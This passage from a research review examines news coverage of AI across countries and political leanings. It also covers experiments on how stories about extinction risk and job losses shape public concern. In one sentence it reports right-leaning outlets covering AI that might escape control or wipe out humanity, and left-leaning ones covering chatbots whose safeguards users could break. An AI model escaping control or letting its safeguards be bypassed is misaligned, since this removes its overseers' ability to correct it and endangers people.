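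No published count of articles appears to cover these weeks. Simon's figures on the volume of AI news and CARMA's on its tone both stop in June 2026. Most of the larger content analyses also leave out television, which carried much of the September coverage that critics complained about. A researcher could run a word search of online news and television transcripts from August through October, then read a sample to separate passing mentions, quoted warnings and stories built around the risk. For now, the 7% from the 27-country study is the best available figure for existential risk in stories about AI's harms, but it covers a period that ended almost two years before Coxon resigned.

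## Comparisons between countries and between outlets

A worldwide figure, such as the 7% of articles on AI's harms that mentioned existential risk, combines coverage from newspapers that treat AI very differently. Researchers comparing countries have found more hopeful coverage in Chinese and Indian papers than in British or American ones. Researchers comparing outlets by their politics have found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets often complain about different things. The outlets also differ in ownership, readership and type, so the differences in coverage are harder to explain than to establish.

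### National hopes and fears

In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang used topic models to compare nine newspapers from Britain, China and India between 2011 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. They treat AI as a sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared vision of the future that a technology will bring. They found both utopian and dystopian stories, as with earlier technologies, and concluded that debates about AI mostly reflected each country's existing priorities, hopes and fears.

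*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* added the United States and covered only generative AI. Its categories come from the scholars Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who paired each common hope about AI with a fear, such as the hope for a life of ease with the fear of becoming obsolete. British and American papers leaned toward the fears, especially lost jobs and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian papers leaned toward the hopes, especially technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. In all four countries, writers mostly presented the technology as a force that would save or ruin society by itself.

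Coverage may follow each country's political and economic stake in AI. If so, American newspapers should also have celebrated technological leadership, because the United States is home to the richest AI companies. An explanation based on national interests can fit almost any result unless researchers say in advance what coverage they expect those interests to produce.

*Global news media coverage of artificial intelligence (AI)* (Ittefaq et al., 2025) compared frames and tone in news from 12 countries, both richer and poorer. According to Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, this was the only earlier large-scale comparison across cultures, and it found North American news more negative than news from other regions. Piper and Pearman object that such studies rely on topic models and word lists, which miss a story's point, and they set out to capture that point directly.

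### The moral of a story

Piper and Pearman searched a news database for articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in 12 English-language outlets from January 1, 2022 to September 9, 2024. The search returned 48,201 articles. They used GPT-4o to identify the three central topics of each article and kept the 8,924 in which AI was one of the three. This filter had an F1 score of 0.85 on 100 articles that people had labeled. For comparison, they also randomly sampled 1,000 rejected articles per region.

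| Region | Outlets | Articles about AI |
|---|---|---|
| North America | *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Globe and Mail* | 2,832 |
| India | *The Times of India*, *Hindustan Times*, *The Hindu* | 3,167 |
| China | *South China Morning Post*, *China Daily* | 1,686 |
| Middle East | *The National*, *Gulf News*, Al Jazeera English | 1,239 |

The researchers then asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce that sentence to at most three moral keywords. For example, if an article reported that a lawyer had filed a brief citing court cases invented by a chatbot, a model might answer that people must check the work they hand to machines, with the keywords "responsibility" and "diligence". They used other prompts to ask whether the article presented AI positively, negatively or neutrally,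 and which industries it concerned. Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, they wrote eight versions of the prompts and picked one at random for each article.

Human raters found GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of a sample of articles, and Gemini's for 82%. This is a lenient test, since a word like "responsibility" is relevant to much of the news. The two models' lists of the most common keywords overlapped only modestly, with the top ten scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers report no human check of the positive and negative labels.

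The morals most typical of North American articles included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Outlets elsewhere more often drew morals about progress, prosperity, community and cooperation. To measure the difference, Piper and Pearman made a list of 13 cautionary keywords and counted the articles with at least one of them. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have one than articles from the other regions.

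The list is a rough measure. It includes only one of the five typically North American words above, "risk". It also includes "trust", "security" and "responsibility", any of which could be the theme of a positive story about two companies forming a partnership.

The regional average also combines articles on very different subjects. North American articles were most negative about AI when they covered politics, and fairly negative when they covered media, entertainment or law. They were generally more positive when they covered healthcare, semiconductors, retail or finance.

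### Whether North American news is simply gloomier

Piper and Pearman attribute most of the gap in cautionary morals to general negativity in North American news. Part of their evidence is the share of articles that the models labeled negative, which they give as single figures for North America and as ranges for other regions. The regional figures below follow from their regression coefficients.

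| Region | Negative, articles about AI | Negative, comparison articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% |
| Middle East | 14.7% | about 21.5% |
| India | about 14% | 14.9% |

North America exceeds the average of the other three regions by about 19 points for articles about AI and about 20 points for the comparison articles. Its outlets therefore stand out no more in their AI articles than in the comparison articles. If the two columns measure the same thing, this is good support for the researchers' reading.

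For the rest of their evidence, they compared the regions again while statistically holding the positive, neutral or negative label constant. The gap in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 points to 5.0, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. After the adjustment, Middle Eastern outlets no longer differed from North American ones, so the remaining gap is with China and India.

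Both parts depend on what the comparison articles are. The same search for "AI" found them, but some mention the technology only in passing, and others matched by accident, such as articles about Air India. Piper and Pearman chose them so that the two groups would be similar in section, length and industry, which is a sensible aim. But the search excluded news that never mentions AI, which is most news, so the comparison articles don't represent ordinary news.

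The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. One version reads "Is AI positively, negatively, or neutrally represented in this story?" The label therefore records how an article portrays AI, which can differ from the article's overall tone. For example, a gloomy article about a war can praise the software that helps doctors treat the wounded. The question has no sensible answer for a comparison article about an airline's delays, so the model may have labeled the mood of the whole story instead. If so, the 33.1% measures attitudes to AI, while the 40.8% measures a mixture of those attitudes and general gloom.

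The adjustment has the same weakness. Portraying AI negatively is one of the main ways journalists express concern about it, so holding portrayal constant removes much of the concern that the researchers wanted to isolate. For example, suppose two countries have news that is equally negative about everything except AI. In the first, 40% of articles about AI portray it negatively, and in the second 10% do. In both, 70% of the negative articles and 40% of the others have a cautionary moral. Cautionary morals then appear in 52% of the first country's AI articles and 43% of the second's, a gap of 9 points. Within each group of articles, the gap is zero. An analyst would conclude that negativity explained the whole gap, although the countries differ only in how much their journalists worry about AI.

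Piper and Pearman acknowledge that an analysis like theirs can't establish causes, but their abstract attributes the pattern to general negativity "rather than" to heightened concern about AI, a stronger claim than their data support. The large gap in the comparison articles makes it plausible that North American papers are more negative in general, but the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 doesn't show how much of their caution about AI comes from that general negativity. A better test would rate the mood of whole articles and include a random sample of the same papers' articles that don't mention AI.

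Unusually favorable coverage elsewhere may also explain part of the gap. *China Daily* is a state newspaper, and two papers from the United Arab Emirates supplied 82% of the Middle Eastern articles about AI. Both countries' governments restrict the press and promote AI as a national strategy. These conditions can't fully explain the gap, because India's privately owned papers were about as favorable. Based on the published coefficients, about a quarter of North American articles portrayed AI positively, compared with more than half in each of the other regions.

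The data also do not show that caution is unique to North America, since none of the 12 outlets is European. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* compares CARMA's 12,000 articles from 2025 by region. Europe was the cautious region, while outlets in the Middle East and North Africa presented AI as an opportunity for development. The finding on the Middle East and North Africa agrees with Piper and Pearman's, although it comes from a vendor.

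### Which risks each country's outlets cover

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers 12,385 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 in which GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI. GPT-4o sorted those effects into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. As in the 27-country study, the percentages are shares of the articles that report a harm.

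| Risk | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 25.2% | 44.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 18.4% |
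| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 16.6% | 18.8% | 15.0% |
| Human–computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% | 6.4% | 8.3% |
| Articles reporting a harm | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as job loss, inequality and energy use, came first in the United States and South Africa. Misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks and propaganda, came first in the other four countries. Privacy and security was the only category where the differences between countries were small enough that they could be due to chance.

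Allaham and colleagues suggest that South Africa's high figures reflect the country's concern with social justice and the legacy of apartheid, and that the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why Israeli outlets wrote more about discrimination and toxic content. These guesses are reasonable, but the evidence comes from very few newsrooms. *Daily Maverick* published 72% of the South African articles, and *The Jerusalem Post* published 71% of the Israeli ones. The gap between South Africa and the United States on discrimination, 24.3% against 20.2%, could also easily be due to chance in a sample of 206 articles.

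India's figures are low partly because its articles listed fewer harms overall, so each article appears in fewer rows of the table. Indian articles averaged about 2.6 negative effects each, as did Israeli ones, compared with 3.0 in American articles and 3.1 in British ones. Indian journalists may therefore have listed fewer harms without caring less about any particular one.

### Left and right

In a 2018 study, Brennen and colleagues found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, including automation, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. Roe and Perkins found no strong polarization in the British headlines they read from 2023, though headlines are too short to show much of it.

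*Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) compared 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. The articles mentioned "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence" and appeared in American and British outlets between May 25, 2019 and May 25, 2021, well before ChatGPT, according to *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023). AllSides, which rates media bias, supplied the political labels. The researchers measured tone with LIWC, the word-counting program Paluch also used in his thesis.

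The difference was associated with concern that AI would magnify social biases, which Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) describes as racial, gender and income disparities. Worries about jobs and privacy did not explain it. Coverage also became more negative after the killing of George Floyd on May 25, 2020, the midpoint of the two years. Yi and colleagues argue that his death made journalists more sensitive to bias.

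The explanation is plausible, but because LIWC ignores context, even a report that a company had repaired a biased hiring program could score as negative. The second year of the study also included a pandemic winter and a bitter presidential election, so tone may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing these articles with coverage of other topics would have helped show whether the decline was specific to AI.

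The political labels may also reflect differences in the type of publication. Dolan lists *The Wall Street Journal* among the conservative outlets and *The New York Times* among the liberal ones. The *Journal* is a business daily, and it was also more favorable to AI than the *Times* or *The Washington Post* in the hand-coded articles from 2021–22. Its politics might explain that, but so might its readers' interest in profits. In the Netherlands, Vergeer (2020) found that business newspapers were generally more favorable to AI than national newspapers.

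The American part of the six-country study has the same difficulty. Allaham and colleagues took their political labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

| Rating | Largest sources | Share of US articles | Articles covering socioeconomic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Mashable, Slate, Vox | 12.3% | 36.7% |
| Left-center | Business Insider, *The Washington Post*, CNBC | 53.4% | 37.7% |
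| Least biased | Benzinga, Channel NewsAsia, UPI | 5.8% | 35.1% |
| Right-center | *Forbes*, *Fortune*, Fox Business | 22.6% | 40.2% |
| Right | Hot Air, NewsBusters, The Daily Caller | 5.8% | 25.7% |

The widest gap in the last column is between the two groups on the right. The right-center group has the highest share of all, but it should fall between the right and the middle if conservative politics made outlets less interested in economic harm. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business published about nine in ten of its articles, and business publications write about jobs and markets. The right group consists mostly of opinion and media-criticism sites that seldom cover company news, so its 25.7% may reflect that kind of site more than conservatives in general.

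### One category, opposite complaints

Misuse was the most common risk in right-biased outlets, appearing in 43.1% of their articles that reported a harm, compared with 36.2% in left-biased outlets. Discrimination and toxicity also appeared more often in right-biased outlets, at 36.1% compared with 24.9%. These percentages alone don't establish that conservative sites cared more than liberal ones about racist algorithms.

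The examples of discrimination that Allaham and colleagues quote differ between right-biased and left-biased outlets. Right-biased outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of color, that chatbots trained on Wikipedia were biased against conservatives, and that moderation software flagged insults to women more readily than insults to men. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage programs that rejected applicants of color, and on a woman whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

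Coverage of misuse divided in a similar way. Writers on the right feared that government would use AI to push a leftist agenda and remove conservative opinion from the internet, while writers on the left feared that extremists would use it to spread far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud. Both kinds of article fit the misuse category, which covers propaganda, censorship and manipulation by anyone.

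These complaints help explain why the results differ from Yi and colleagues' finding that liberal outlets worried more about social bias. A category that also includes bias against conservatives will contain articles from both sides. The earlier study also ended before the public had chatbots and could argue about the chatbots' politics. And NewsBusters supplied about a quarter of the right group's roughly 460 articles. Its writers look for liberal bias in the media and were likely to find it in AI too, so the 36.1% could be noticeably lower without them.

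The two sides' shares were almost equal on misinformation, at 21.6% on the left and 20.8% on the right, and both worried about its effect on elections. Their articles on human–computer interaction differed more. Left-biased outlets described doctors who accepted a program's advice without enough scrutiny, while right-biased ones described AI replacing human relationships and making people lonelier.

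The study has no separate category for extinction. Articles about it mostly fall under safety failures and limitations, along with those about ordinary errors and software whose decisions nobody can explain. An article about terrorists using AI to build a weapon that could kill millions would normally go under misuse. Safety failures and limitations made up 20.1% of American articles, but the paper doesn't report how many articles were about extinction. Within this category, left-biased outlets concentrated on unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards users could easily break, while right-biased outlets concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity or escape its control.

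The same team's 27-country study also found more mentions of existential risk in right-leaning outlets. This is limited confirmation because both studies covered the same period and used the same database of online news.

All these comparisons include only articles that the researchers could download. They found 178,172 articles at recognized news outlets in the six countries and collected 31,252 of them, or 17.5%. As in the 27-country study, paywalls and dead links prevented them from collecting the rest. *The Wall Street Journal* published 1,112 of the articles about AI in Piper and Pearman's corpus, but it isn't among the five largest sources in any of the political groups here. A group made up of free opinion sites is a poor sample of what American conservatives read, particularly those who subscribe to a newspaper.

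The political pattern may have changed since the articles appeared. In July 2026, Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* described some conservative commentators calling AI an "existential threat" to civilization or attacking data centers, while others wanted the industry to keep growing. Media Matters is a liberal group that monitors conservative media, and its piece described prominent figures rather than counting articles. That September, NewsBusters accused the American networks of hysteria when they led with warnings of extinction.

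## Experiments that show people different stories about AI

Right-leaning American outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, but a content analysis can't show whether those articles made anyone more afraid. Their readers may already have been more afraid, and may have chosen the outlets for that reason.

Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding at random who reads what. Suppose they randomly assign half of 2,000 people to read an article about extinction and show the other half nothing. In groups that large, the two halves will be about the same in age, education and anxiety beforehand. If 47% of the readers and 40% of the others then say that AI worries them, the article is the likely cause of the difference.

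*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published before ChatGPT's launch, describes an experiment in a nationally representative online survey. Some participants read a sentence presenting AI as social progress, and others read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

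*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion on existential risk. The median estimate of the risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the study didn't randomly assign anyone to a comparison group that heard something else, so it's hard to tell whether the event persuaded people or they were being polite to the speaker.

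Reading one text in a survey is still a poor substitute for months of news. Participants read what the researchers give them, while newspaper readers skip most articles. Participants also usually answer questions minutes later, so the results don't show whether an effect would fade within a week or grow if more such articles followed. By 2024, most people, including most of those in comparison groups, had already come across warnings about AI, so an experiment measured only what one more text added. That could be very little even if the earlier coverage had changed their minds a great deal.

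### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi ran the first on February 1, 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on May 21 with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on June 13 with 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and nobody took part twice.

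Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

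Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

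| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
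| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some results will look impressive by chance, so they adjusted the P values upward.

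The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The largest effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Concern about immediate risks did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose.

The one result pointing the other way is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in Study 3, whose published estimates and unadjusted P values imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its three ten-point ratings of immediate risks. But the two studies' estimates for impact differ by more than chance would usually produce, and their methods also differed. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement per type of risk, while Study 3's participants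 were American and rated all the statements. A small distracting effect in Britain therefore remains possible.

Regardless of the headlines, participants in the third study also rated immediate risks well above existential ones on capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks, which is fair for those two questions. But participants rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact. That is odd, because a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Some participants may have picked a high number for anything that sounded bad.

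### The distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments to test a common complaint about AI news. In 2023, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Applied to the public, the complaint rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Stories about extinction make people more concerned about extinction.
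2. People have a limited amount of concern, so more of it for extinction leaves less for present harms.

The argument's conclusion is that stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms. The experiments support the first premise, but concern about present harms did not reliably fall, so the second premise is doubtful. In Study 1, concern about one danger even seems to have spread to the other, perhaps because a frightening headline makes AI in general look more dangerous.

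A defender of the argument could reply that concern is limited but that five headlines weren't enough to exhaust it. The extra worry might also have reduced concern about climate change or crime rather than biased algorithms. Rating scales also let participants give every risk a 9, whereas someone deciding which charity to support or which issue to raise with a politician has to choose. A better test of the second premise would have people read the headlines and then divide ten minutes or ten dollars among several problems. Participants in the first two studies did rank outcomes, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings.

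An experiment with one exposure can't show whether someone who reads about extinction every day for a month would grow steadily more afraid, get used to the idea or stop reading. Still, those who think that distraction builds up over time would need to explain why the first exposure had no consistent effect.

The finding doesn't cover competition for space in the news. An editor with room for one AI story on the front page may choose a warning about extinction over a report on a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error. Readers then miss the second story, even if the first leaves their existing concerns intact. To estimate that loss, researchers would compare the group that read about existential risk with the group that read about immediate risks, because the control group read nothing. They would also need to know whether editors make such substitutions. Such choices don't seem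 to have been common on free news sites in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, when, by Ryazanov and colleagues' counts, mentions of other dangers from AI grew faster than mentions of extinction.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention unresolved. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported for political debate too, though experiments on the public can't show whether lawmakers are distracted.

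### Job losses and what people want governments to do

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about losing work to AI when the threat seems close. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or one of three short texts, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In each text, experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. Each text gave a different date for this (2026, 2030 or 2060).

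The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that three texts forecasting mass job losses by different dates, taken together, increased concern about unemployment but left policy preferences unchanged. The policies included a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. Nearer dates did not generally cause more concern. Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. A forecast of mass job losses in 2026 may well have sounded far-fetched in March 2024. People who have since seen AI agents do a day's programming might react differently to an equally short deadline.

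Menon and Zhang used forecasts, whereas *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes* describes an online experiment using news coverage of both the benefits and risks of AI. The researchers varied whether the coverage placed AI's effects in the near or distant future. They drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than close ones. If so, the timeframe alone could change how readers weigh benefits against risks, even in a balanced article. Researchers who coded articles only for tone would put the two versions in the same category.

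A larger experiment did change what people wanted from government. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read one of three statements about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined the two. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows each statement's effect in percentage points.

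| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Bad news about jobs thus affected the demand for intervention more than good news did. The effect of the balanced statement was closer to that of the pessimistic statement than to that of the optimistic one, so a journalist who gives both sides equal space may still change readers' views.

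It is less clear why this experiment moved policy views when Menon and Zhang's did not. One difference is that Battiston and colleagues wrote their texts as statements by a fictitious politician, who promised policies to match the forecast. In the pessimistic text, the politician promised to protect workers. In Entman's terms, participants received a remedy along with the problem, and the promised remedy may account for some of the effect. News stories often describe a problem without proposing a remedy, so a report on layoffs may have a smaller effect than the 6.7 points found here.

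When Battiston and colleagues asked about specific policies, how optimistic the statement was mattered less. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, though some effects were only marginally significant. Just bringing up the subject may have led people to favor doing something about it, which would be closer to agenda-setting than to framing.

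*Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, a 2025 political science conference paper by Tobias Heinrich, Allison Archer and Chris Witko, outlines two linked experiments in Britain and the United States. They vary what AI does to companies that people in a region know, and examine how the story affects people's feelings about AI. They also examine whether people choose to engage with the news at all, which most of these experiments leave out. The abstract gives no results, but the researchers expect layoffs to attract attention and worsen the public's mood whether the company is thriving or failing. If they are right, readers would get a more negative picture of AI than the full mix of newspaper articles presents, because they would skip the stories about profits and read the ones about lost jobs.

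Most experiments change the topic and the tone of a text together, which makes it hard to tell which one had the effect. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a design that separates them. Each participant read one of six mock newspaper articles about robots that work alongside people in factories. Each article was either positive or negative and dealt with job security, safety or workers' autonomy. Researchers can therefore compare a negative article about jobs with a negative one about safety or a positive one about jobs.

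### Whether concrete harms mobilize people better

Campaigners have drawn advice from research like this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. They say this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

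The writers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the communications agency Blue State, and they are open about wanting "to mobilize at least some groups of the public" behind AI regulation. That aim gives them a reason to conclude that some message works. It doesn't bias them against extinction as a topic, because they take the danger seriously and hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce it. In *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, they say the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", but in the paper's limitations section they call that outcome contingent and warn that campaigns could stall at symbolic measures.

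The main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk had the lowest average score, but it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

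A ranking shows which message people prefer, but without a control group it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 9% after reading about extinction and 12% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs, although it nearly doubled signatures. The ranking also depends on the wording of just three messages per theme. A single poorly received sentence about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), on research for advocates, reports another difficulty, the public's poor grasp of what AI is. Because of this, the institute ran a pilot survey on definitions before testing any messages in its survey experiments.

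People also misjudge what they will do. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one on the website. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that politicizing the subject shifts preferences but makes people less likely to mobilize. Menon and Zhang's participants became more worried about jobs without wanting new policies. Similarly, people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected the risk to politics.

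Participants in all of Hoes and Gilardi's groups found immediate harms more likely than existential ones, so campaigners who talk about jobs start with a more receptive audience. But participants who read headlines about extinction took the danger slightly more seriously, which is evidence against the idea that people refuse to think about it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that avoiding the thought of death affects how people respond to messages about AI.

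They also cite Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The timing fits their argument, but that coverage included a lawsuit, which may have prompted people to look up the law. Their paper also predates the response to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. Within about 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026), Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty. These were politicians' reactions rather than the public's, but they weaken the claim that extinction warnings have no effect.

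Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also recorded whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, and their data are public. Comparing signatures between the group that read about extinction and the group that read about immediate harms would measure mobilization more directly than any ranking of messages.

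## Surveys that connect people's news use to their views of AI

To learn whether months of ordinary news change people's views of AI, researchers have to ask people which outlets they use and what they think of AI, then compare the answers. In the most thorough study of this kind, news use helped people find out about ChatGPT but had no detectable effect on whether they expected it to help or harm society.

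### The media panic hypothesis

Many critics of AI coverage assume a much larger effect. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, writes a newsletter called *AI Panic* about what she considers exaggerated fear of the technology. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes the claim in detail and describes a cycle of four stages. At first only specialists know about a new technology, and fear is low. Fear then rises as campaigners, threatened industries and politicians repeat alarming claims, and journalists join in because such stories attract readers. It falls once people use the technology and like it, and finally the critics move on to something newer. The report's earlier examples include novels, films and jazz. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and a murder.

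In May 2023, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage of a panic, before the peak, and urged lawmakers to delay rules aimed at it. They said the news media play a crucial role in bringing a panic to its height, but they supported this with historical anecdotes and a list of lurid headlines, not survey data. Freethink also argued that the public was getting a science-fiction version of AI, and quoted Nick Diakopoulos, who called this the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. He later co-wrote the 27-country study, in which economic harm was mentioned far more often than extinction.

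If the hypothesis is right, coverage of a product like ChatGPT should grow and become more negative after its launch, and public opinion should follow. People who follow the news most, especially from the most negative outlets, should also change their views the most. This last prediction is the most informative, because the same events can make both coverage and opinion more negative even if coverage doesn't affect opinion. The word "panic" implies that the fear is out of proportion to the danger, which an opinion survey can't establish.

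### The Dutch linkage study

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (2025), Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues tested these predictions in the Netherlands with a linkage study, which joins survey answers to a content analysis of the outlets each respondent uses. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT, published between January 1 and October 31, 2023, by eight national newspapers, the websites of six of those newspapers and three online-only outlets. A program translated each sentence that named ChatGPT into English and labeled it positive, neutral or negative toward ChatGPT. On 100 sentences, its labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). An article's tone was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones, so it ran from −1 to 1.

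The researchers also wanted to measure how large an effect on society each article attributed to ChatGPT. They found no existing automated measure, so they used two rough substitutes: how far the tone was from neutral in either direction, and whether the sentences contained more "strong" words than "weak" ones.

The researchers recruited 2,216 adults from an online panel and asked how many days a week they used each outlet. Four later waves included questions about ChatGPT. After removing careless respondents and some others, the researchers had 1,212 people in January–February 2023, 1,083 in March–April, 910 in July–August and 750 in September–October. Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rated its effect on society on two seven-point scales, one from no effect to a large effect and the other from worse to better.

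To see how the linkage works, suppose that in the four weeks before a survey wave, a newspaper published 10 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.3, and a website published 20 with an average tone of +0.1. One respondent reads the newspaper six days a week and the website one day a week. Another reads only the website, every day.

| Respondent | Amount of exposure | Exposure to tone |
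|---|---|---|
| Mostly the newspaper | (6 × 10) + (1 × 20) = 80 | (6 × 10 × −0.3) + (1 × 20 × 0.1) = −16 |
| Only the website | 7 × 20 = 140 | 7 × 20 × 0.1 = +14 |

If tone persuades people, the newspaper reader's view of ChatGPT should worsen compared with the website reader's. The researchers controlled for each person's previous answer in order to test for changes since the last wave. They also controlled for age, education, use of television and social media, and attitudes to technology.

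| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Outlets write more about ChatGPT | No. Coverage rose at first, then fell, with a slight decline overall |
| More people have heard of it | Yes: 56%, 73%, 84% and 88% in the four waves |
| People with more exposure to articles hear of it sooner | Yes |
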